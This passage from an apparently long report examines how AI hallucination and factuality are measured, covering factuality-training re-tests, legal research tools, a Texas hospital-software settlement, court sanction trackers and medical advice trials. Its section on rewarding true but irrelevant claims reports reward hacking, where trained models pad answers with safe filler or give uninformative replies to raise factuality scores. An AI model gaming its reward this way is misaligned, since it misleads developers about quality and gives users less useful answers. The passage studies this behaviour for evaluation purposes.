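The source of evidence made the largest difference to biographies. Web search supported 35.1% of the untrained model's claims, but the subject's Wikipedia article supported only 14.0%. Switching from web search to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points for all the models that wrote full answers, and it changed the ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. So the finding that no method clearly improves precision on full-length biographies depends partly on using web evidence.

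A reference source broader than a single article may cause fewer problems. The original *FactAlign* (2024) paper reports that replacing Google with a search over Wikipedia made very little difference to its evaluation. In the re-test, the released FactAlign model gained 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 points with an index of all Wikipedia. Restricting the evidence to one article is much stricter, because many true facts about a person appear elsewhere.

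Figures from different teams are even harder to compare. For biographies by this same untrained Llama model, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured a precision of 25.9% with VeriScore, while *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) measured 8.0% with retrieved Wikipedia passages. The sets of people differed somewhat between the re-test and the other studies, which may explain part of the spread. But using 25.9% as the "before" score and 35.1% as the "after" score would show a gain of nine points without any training. Regenerating the LongFact questions in 2026 also shifted scores for an identical model by about 19 points.

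The choice of *K* moved F1 by more than 0.1. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested, so a model's score depends on which other models are tested. When these included five versions of FAITH, which gave very short answers, *K* fell to 5 and the untrained model scored 0.44 on biographies. With *K* = 29, the same answers scored 0.33. The models that wrote full biographies stayed in the same order, so the choice of *K* is a bigger problem when comparing scores across papers than within one. *HalluLens* (2025) reports an even larger difference for GPT-4 Turbo on LongFact, which scored 95.0 at *K* = 64 and 66.4 at *K* = 178.

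No value of *K* is obviously correct. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower than the median number of all claims and so gives higher scores. Jafari and colleagues avoid *K* by extracting a list of facts from reference documents, weighting them by importance, and checking how many appear in the answer. This method comes closer to measuring what a reader wants from a biography, but it depends on finding good documents.

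For the models that wrote full answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO had the highest precision before filtering, at 62.4%, but afterward it scored 47.1%, below the untrained model's 49.1%.

Seemingly technical scoring rules can change the results a great deal. VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims in two runs for fewer than half of the answers, so some of the variation arises before checking starts. An answer with no claims gets a precision of zero, which gives FAITH a precision of 0.101 on Alpaca-Fact. Leaving out those answers raises it to 0.781. For the short questions, replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 42% to 47%, but the large losses for FactGRPO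 and FAITH remained.

### What people made of the verdicts

Two members of the team independently labeled 300 claims from the common test. They saw the search results but not VeriScore's verdicts. Both marked 24 as not being claims.

The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labeled for web support. VeriScore's verdicts matched one annotator's on 80% of claims and the other's on 75%, so it did about as well as a second person would. The match rate was 84% on the 203 claims where the annotators agreed, but those are probably the easier ones, so this figure doesn't show that VeriScore outperformed the annotators.

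When the annotators agreed on a verdict, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted but only 65% of its rejections. They thought the evidence supported the other 35% of the rejected claims. If these shares held for all of the untrained model's biography claims, its precision would be about 57% (0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35) instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the audit included other prompts and the calculation ignores disputed claims. Still, the correction is larger than FactGRPO's published gain on biographies, so a developer could easily discard a usable model because of the checker's errors.

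The relevance filter was also too strict. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops in precision after filtering are probably overstated.

### Rewarding true but irrelevant claims

When a developer trains a model to maximize a score, the model may learn to raise the score without getting better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For a properly formatted answer, FactGRPO's reward is

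*S* / (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *S*) + 0.1 × *w*,

where *w* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The published main version sets λ to zero. An answer that says nothing useful can therefore lose at most 0.1 for it, while a string of safe facts can bring the first term close to 1.

In one prompt, Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. A model trained with this reward, but without the *w* term, replied that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. That answer scored 0.93 on the first term. A real biography with 12 supported claims out of 24 would score 12/25, or 0.48, and at most 0.58 with the quality bonus. A reader would learn nothing about Suarez from the higher-scoring answer, although admitting ignorance is at least honest.

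Adding the *w* term to the training made little difference in the re-test. Among the models that wrote full answers, the share of biographies containing supported but irrelevant claims ranged from 36% for FactGRPO to 46%, so the re-test doesn't show that FactGRPO learned to produce more filler than the others. The example shows that the reward favors filler, but the training may have been too short for the model to exploit that preference much.

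Longer training gives clearer evidence. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested several versions of their reward and asked GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
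| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factuality scores but the least preferred answers, so a developer who looked only at the factuality metric would have chosen the worse model. When the researchers read those answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. They chose the version with the quality term, although its measured precision was about six points lower.

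Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) saw the same side effect in a different model. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, they trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward. The share of unsupported claims in biographies fell from 76.2% to 51.7%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The trained model tended to replace informative statements with general, trivially true ones.

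Their alternative gives an answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Extra true claims don't increase the reward, and each one adds a risk of losing it. With this reward, the unsupported share fell further, to 45.8%, and the AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9. The number of claims per biography dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. But a model can also exploit this reward by writing brief, uninformative answers, which are unlikely to contradict anything. This happened when the training put too little weight on staying close to the original model.

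### Which conclusions survive the small training runs

In the common test, the team ran each method once on the same 8-billion-parameter model and updated only a small set of added parameters. For FactGRPO, they ran 400 training steps on one or a few processors at a time, compared with roughly 3,700 steps on 40 processors in the original work. Before testing it, they predicted a gain far below the published one. When they reproduced the original setting, the biography score rose by 1.1 points and the Alpaca-Fact score by 2.8. With about a tenth of the training, they got roughly a tenth of the improvement that the original paper reports.

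These results therefore don't show that the methods fail at full scale. The Qwen experiment is evidence that training on VeriScore can substantially reduce unsupported claims, at least as an automatic checker measures them. Amatya and colleagues found no clear difference between methods that learn from fresh answers during training and those that use a fixed set, but this is also weak evidence, because short runs would tend to hide a difference.

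The test could detect a difference of 0.017 in F1, so it would almost certainly have found gains of 20 points if these cheaper versions of the methods had produced them. A developer with a similar budget shouldn't expect the published improvements.

The team measured the effects of the scoring choices by rescoring existing answers, so these effects don't depend on training length, though they could be larger or smaller for stronger models. The reduced training also doesn't affect the KnowRL finding, which came from the developers' own released model.

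## Accuracy claims for legal and hospital products

Buyers of AI products for lawyers and hospitals may have little evidence of accuracy beyond the vendors' own claims. In 2023 and 2024, publishers of legal databases advertised their research tools as avoiding hallucinations, and a company that summarizes hospital records advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one per 100,000. The value of these claims depended on what the vendors counted as a hallucination and how many outputs they had checked.

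### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated the American market for legal research. Both added chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research "to nearly zero".

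Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools in spring 2024 and released a preprint that year. They registered their 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't select questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. The set had 80 general research questions, some from practice bar exams, and 70 about recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions. Another 30 were simple factual questions about cases. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, such as that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

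The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support a key claim, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, didn't address the question or gave no sources for its claims. They counted all other answers as accurate. Another grader independently labeled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

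| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI, the Thomson Reuters tool, so often gave incomplete answers. It searches articles by the company's own lawyers instead of court decisions, so it often had nothing relevant to draw on. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations.

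Westlaw's higher hallucination rate is partly due to its longer answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single error makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. If errors were independent and equally common per word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate from 17% to about 26%. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap.

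Chance explains less. The 95% margin on a rate of 17% from 202 questions is

1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 / 202) = 0.052,

or about 5 points either way. The margin on Westlaw's 33% is 6.5 points, so the ranges for the two tools (12% to 22% and 26% to 40%) don't overlap. Rates for single types of question are much less certain. For the 22 false-premise questions, the margin on a rate of 17% would be about 16 points.

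The most obvious objection to the study is that its questions may not resemble the ones lawyers usually ask, and these margins don't account for that. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates don't estimate how often the tools err in daily use. They reply that only the vendors know what lawyers ask, and that the study's purpose was to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising implied. Their reply seems right, because errors on even deliberately difficult questions can refute a claim of "nearly zero". But a lawyer can't use the resulting 17% as the chance that an ordinary answer is wrong.

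Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from the researchers to test AI-Assisted Research. It gave them access only after they had released their initial results, which covered Ask Practical Law AI.

The rates are now historical. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and Magesh and colleagues state that their results don't apply to it. Yet *Handling Hallucinations*, a June 2026 blog post from UNC Law Library, still gives 17% to 33%, in the present tense, as the rate for legal research systems that use retrieval.

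### A correct answer with the wrong case

A tool can state the law correctly but cite an irrelevant case. Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which it does under the 2015 decision *Obergefell v. Hodges*. The table, adapted from their examples, shows how different answers count under three definitions.

| Answer | Is the statement true? | Does the cited case exist? | Magesh and colleagues' definition |
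|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | yes | yes | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | yes | yes | hallucination |
| Yes, without a citation | yes | no citation | incomplete |
| No, citing a real case | no | yes | hallucination |

The answer citing *Miranda* is factually correct but not faithful to the source it cites. Suppose, for example, that a tool gives 100 answers, all citing real cases. Ten are false, another seven are true but cite a case that doesn't support them, and the other 83 have neither problem. The tool's hallucination rate is 17% under the study's definition, 10% if only false statements count, and 0% if only invented cases count.

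LexisNexis's claim about "linked" citations fits the last definition best. With its second-generation tool, the company clarified that "our promise is not perfection" and that it promises only that linked citations are free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues object that, under that definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still count as hallucination-free. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with an opinion by a different judge.

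A lawyer who mistakes the narrow promise for the broad one may click the link, see a real case and stop there. That check catches invented cases but misses real cases that are misused. In another test answer, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had held, an error that can be caught only by reading the decision.

The study's definition of hallucination is also stricter than ordinary faithfulness, because the source must be good law as well as support the claim. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. An automatic checker that only compares sentences with a supplied text could miss this error, since *Lopez* describes the rule it overturns. But the researchers acknowledge that an overruled case can still give a lawyer a useful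 starting point, so an answer that contains a hallucination by their definition may still be useful.

### Longer legal tasks in 2026

More recent tests give AI agents whole assignments. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in 2026. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes an example task in which an agent must review the contracts in a fictional $458 million acquisition and write a memo. The memo is graded on 57 criteria, and the agent fails the task if it misses any of them.

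The version run by Artificial Analysis has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also compares each piece of work with the documents supplied for the task and gives no credit if there is a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Three language models from different developers act as judges, and the score is the average share of them that pass the work on every criterion. These were some of the results on December 3, 2026:

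| System | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

The best system had only about four material hallucinations in all 120 tasks, although a reader could easily take its score to mean that it hallucinates in four tasks out of five. Nearly all the credit it lost was for missing criteria. If a system had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all the criteria in a 57-criterion task less than 4% of the time.

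Hallucinations matter much more for Muse Spark 1.3, which meets the largest share of criteria of the 15 leading entries but ranks tenth, with an average of more than one material hallucination per task. A law firm that looked only at the share of criteria met would probably choose it over Astra for Law and then have to find and correct far more misleading statements.

The figures of 17% and 3% do not show that hallucinations in legal AI have fallen since 2024, because the newer test measures faithfulness to supplied documents, while the Stanford-led study used questions about the law itself. The newer test's 15 leading entries also include no LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products. In addition, the top system's result is based on only four hallucinations. If each occurred in a different task, the 95% range for the share of tasks with a hallucination would be about 1% to 8%.

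An advertised score on "Harvey's benchmark" may not come from this version of the test. Vals AI, another testing company, runs its own modified version and warns that its results aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis's own scores also changed meaning when version 1.1 added the hallucination rule.

### Pieces Technologies and 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, it advertised a rate under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate, for "severe" ones. The Texas Attorney General alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and that the company had deceived hospitals about its products, violating the state's consumer protection law. At least four major Texas hospitals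 were using the products.

The settlement, announced in September 2024, carries no financial penalty. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its stated hallucination rate was accurate. It argued that the Attorney General's press release had misrepresented the agreement, and that the industry has no standard way to classify the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries. The settlement therefore doesn't establish the true rate.

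The Texas settlement restricts how Pieces can advertise. For five years, whenever the company uses a metric to describe its AI's output, it must disclose the metric's definition and calculation method, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers about the products' limitations and known or potential harmful uses. It can withhold the metric's definition and calculation method if an independent auditor's findings support the advertised claim. A hospital might then learn that an auditor had confirmed a low rate of "severe" hallucinations without learning which errors count as severe.

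Even with a clear definition, an error rate this low is very hard to demonstrate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper 95% confidence limit, the highest error rate that is still plausible after *n* checks find no errors. For small rates, this limit is about 3/*n*.

| Items checked without finding an error | Upper 95% limit on the error rate |
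|---|---|
| 202 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If one severe error turns up, the number rises to about 474,000. A doctor who spent five minutes on each summary would need 25,000 hours to check 300,000 of them, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

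Pieces Technologies had enough summaries for such a test. In a press release marking its millionth summary, the company said its severe hallucination rate was less than 0.1%. If both advertised rates are shares of summaries, a million summaries could contain up to 1,000 severe hallucinations at that rate, but only up to 10 at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The claims don't contradict each other, since both are upper limits, but a hospital would want to know what evidence justified the hundredfold difference.

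Pieces reduced doctors' work by using AI to screen the summaries. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selected random summaries, that an "adversarial" AI flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and that a physician then reviewed and corrected the flagged ones. The physician can dismiss false alarms, which is an advantage over using an automatic checker alone, but doesn't see severe errors that the AI misses.

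Suppose the AI screens 300,000 summaries and the physician confirms no severe errors among those it flags. The upper limit on the severe error rate is 1 in 100,000 only if the AI flags nearly every severe error. If it flags half, the limit is 2 in 100,000, and if it flags a tenth, the limit is 1 in 10,000. To estimate the AI's detection rate, Pieces would need to have physicians read some unflagged summaries, or insert known errors and count how many the AI flags, but the spokesperson described neither step.

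The error rate also depends on whether it counts single statements or whole summaries. If it counts statements and each summary contains 20, one error per 100,000 statements could mean an error in one of every 5,000 summaries.

A low hallucination rate can also leave out most of the errors that matter to a doctor. Stanford University (2026) reported physicians' feedback on 100 hospital summaries written with a different system, MedAgentBrief. Hallucinations appeared in 2% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, so between 25 and 47 summaries had some problem, depending on the overlap. The one summary that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm did not mention that the patient had already completed a course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers later judged that it posed no risk, but a hallucination rate would not have counted the omission in any case.

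### Fabricated citations in court

Courts can sanction lawyers who trust a tool too much. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

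Some later penalties were harsher. In December 2025, a federal court in Mississippi disqualified a lawyer who had used the chatbot Grok, imposed a fine and ordered an audit of all past filings. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Removing a lawyer also hurts the client, who has to find a new one mid-case. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. That wording covers misused real cases as well as invented ones.

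Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives recent quarterly counts of 462, 435 and 376, followed by 117 in the unfinished fourth quarter. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200, although some decisions may be added late.

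Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, which is plausible, but the counts alone can't confirm it. The number of recorded cases is roughly

AI-assisted filings × share with hallucinated material × share of those that a court notices and writes about.

If people make 100,000 filings with AI's help, 1% contain hallucinated material and courts mention half of those, the database gains 500 entries. If AI use then doubles and the share with hallucinated material falls to 0.5%, the database again gains 500, even though each filing is half as likely to contain such material. The count could also fall without the tools improving, if lawyers check more citations or judges stop mentioning routine mistakes. The database probably misses many citations of real cases for propositions they don't support, which are harder for a court to spot than citations of cases that don't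 exist.

The counts also don't show whether lawyers make more errors than people representing themselves. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally put 64% of the tracker's entries in that group and 18% in the group for lawyers. He warns that these shares aren't error rates, which would require knowing how many filings each group made with AI. The tracker also includes suspected and disputed cases.

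A law firm can't use the database of hallucinated case law incidents to choose a product. Most entries up to mid-December 2025 did not identify the model, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). Even if every entry did, a tool with ten times as many users would appear about ten times as often at the same error rate.

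## A medical advice trial: models tested alone and with people

Lawyers and doctors can often recognize a bad answer in their own field, but patients usually can't, and many consult a chatbot before seeing a provider. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. An accurate answer helps them only if it leads to the right decision, and a randomized trial at Oxford found that it often doesn't. Three models named a relevant medical condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them written cases, but people using the same models on the same cases named one only about a third of the time.

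### Ten cases, three models and a control group

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Participants read short medical cases, imagined being the patient, and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. They also listed the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

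The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full text of each case 60 times, with no person involved.

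| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% in each group | under 44.2% in each group |
| Control group | about 47% | no significant difference from people using a model |

The 47% is an estimate from the paper's odds ratio. If a third of the responses from people using a model named a relevant condition, their odds of doing so were 0.5. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high, or 0.88, which is a probability of 47%. In all four groups, most people chose the wrong level of care, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

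In an online summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That is true of naming medical conditions, but the trial found no significant difference in where people chose to seek care, so it doesn't show that the models made those choices worse.

The drop from 95% to about a third may also exaggerate how much went wrong. An answer counted as correct if it listed any relevant condition, with no penalty for listing irrelevant ones. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more has more chances of a match. This problem doesn't affect the level-of-care scores, because every answer is one choice out of five. The gap in those scores is much smaller, at 56% for the models alone and 43% for the participants.

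### Where the right answer got lost

When people described the cases themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

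The models also mixed correct suggestions with wrong ones, mentioning 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Sometimes a model focused on an incidental detail, such as the words "Saudi Arabia", or added wrong suggestions to a correct one after the user supplied more information. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One got the right advice, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

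People then had to choose among the models' suggestions, and they did little better than if they had picked at random. Of the conditions on their final lists, 38.7% were correct. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common each kind of failure is. The figures on which conditions the models mentioned are more reliable because they come from a search of all the conversations.

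### From a right answer to a right decision

An error rate for a model's answers covers only part of what determines a patient's decision. Suppose a model names a relevant condition in 95% of cases when it has all the facts. When a patient describes the case instead, 72% of those correct answers still appear, and the patient then keeps half of them. The share of patients who end up with a relevant condition is

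0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.34.

These are roughly the trial's figures, assuming for simplicity that nobody names a relevant condition the model didn't mention. A perfect model would raise the result only to 36%. If patients kept three quarters of the correct suggestions instead of half, the result would rise to 51%. A developer who tests the model alone would work on the stage with the least room for improvement.

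The choice of where to seek care needs a slightly different calculation, because people can choose well after bad advice. Let *a* be the chance that the advice is right, *r* the chance that a person chooses correctly after right advice, and *s* the chance that they choose correctly after wrong advice. Then

share of correct decisions = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*.

With invented values of 50% for *r* and 34% for *s*, advice that is right 56% of the time leads to correct decisions 43% of the time. If the advice became right 90% of the time, a gain of 34 points, correct decisions would rise by only about 5 points, to 48%, because people don't follow the advice closely enough for its quality to matter much.

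### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers commonly test medical models on exam questions, which are much cheaper than a trial. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their cases from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their exam scores on a topic were largely uncorrelated with how well people using them did on the matching case. In several instances, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the case.

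GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use lay language and invent no symptoms. This seems closer to real use than testing a model alone, but the simulated patients did better than real people on both measures. They chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which cases real people would find hard. When choosing care with GPT-4o, real people scored about 10 points higher on cases where simulated patients scored 30 points higher. For naming conditions, the scores of simulated patients and real people had no detectable relationship for any of the three models. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten cases per model, and a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

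The simulated patients varied far less than real ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care they needed. A test like this could easily miss the problem with the two hemorrhage descriptions, where a small difference in wording changed the advice. The test used only one simulator with one prompt, so a better simulation might predict people's results more closely.

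### Newer models, real symptoms and doctors

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now old models, and nobody in the trial was ill. A sick person can answer follow-up questions that a written case doesn't cover and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would too. None of the studies below repeats the Oxford design with newer models, though each tests part of how people get from symptoms to a decision.

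Some 2026 models still gave advice before they had the necessary facts. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent messages from four scripted patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One patient first said that food poisoning might have caused their vomiting, and only later disclosed diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, a potentially life-threatening combination. No model asked this patient about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions.

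A short instruction to ask questions first reduced that number to zero. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. The models were better at catching dangerous plans, such as sleeping it off, and corrected 8 of 9 without the instruction. The test used only four scripts, each run once per model and condition, so it can show that the problem occurs but not how often.

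The most favorable evidence comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's experimental symptom checker with 13,917 Fitbit users who had real symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned users to an ordinary chat, where they decided what to mention, or to one of four versions in which the model asked for more information. Those versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the ordinary chat. This suggests that a model could recover much of the information lost in the Oxford conversations by asking for it.

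Clinicians also compared the system's lists of possible diagnoses with lists that other clinicians had written from the same conversations. The system's list was more likely to include the diagnosis that the user later reported from a healthcare provider. This comparison somewhat favors the system, because the clinicians couldn't ask questions. Only 9% of the users reported a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis anywhere in the top five counted as a success, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure whether users took up the correct suggestion. The Oxford participants lost about half of the correct suggestions at that stage. The study also did not measure whether users sought the right care.

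Doctors also fail to use some of a model's good suggestions. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models), 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans compared with conventional resources. But the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them, and their plans scored below those of many AI systems working alone. If they had adopted everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's own. A good model can therefore improve decisions, at least on written cases, but its score when tested alone still overstates what its users will achieve.

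Even a test of models alone can give very different error rates depending on how they have to answer. An earlier study in *Nature Medicine* had reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 64 answers, to 16 versions each of four cases, and the prompt required a choice from A to D and ruled out clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each case to six other models:

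| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Emergencies with too little care recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured prompt | one of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | one of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | free text | 50% |

In every free-text failure, the model recommended same-day care, which the graders classed as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Same-day care may still be too slow for a severe asthma attack, but someone who reads that a chatbot missed half of all emergencies will probably imagine it telling patients to stay at home. The free-text answers also often told patients to seek more urgent care if they had certain signs. The safety of that advice depends on whether patients check for those signs, which a test of a single reply can't measure.

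### How HealthBench scores a reply

OpenAI's HealthBench is an attempt to get closer to real use than exam questions do. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model writes the next reply, and a checker, GPT-4.1, decides whether that reply meets each of a list of criteria that doctors have written for the conversation. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative for things a reply should avoid. The score for a conversation is

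points for the criteria met / all the positive points available,

and the benchmark score is the average over conversations.

Suppose the criteria for the vomiting patient give 10 points for saying when to get urgent care, 6 for asking about illness and medication, and 4 for advising small sips of fluid (these values are invented). A reply that only explains when to get urgent care scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. A reply that asks about illness and medication and recommends small sips of fluid, but doesn't mention urgent care, also scores 50%. The two replies could have very different consequences for someone with diabetes who reads no further.

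A score near 50 therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's advice is unsafe, or that half of its replies are correct. It also depends heavily on which criteria and conversations the score covers, as a chart from OpenAI shows:

| Model | Full HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |

The Hard set contains 1,000 difficult conversations. The Consensus set uses only 34 general criteria that several physicians have validated, such as whether a reply refers an emergency appropriately. Depending on the set, o4-mini scores 18, 50 or 92 on HealthBench. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst replies are. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower.

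Estimating safety requires considering how much harm an error could do. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate the harm from taking or omitting each possible action. Following the AI systems' recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Their checker often counted an action as omitted if the reply only implied it, so the risk would be lower than these rates for a doctor who filled in the obvious steps.

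### How far doctors agree with the checker and each other

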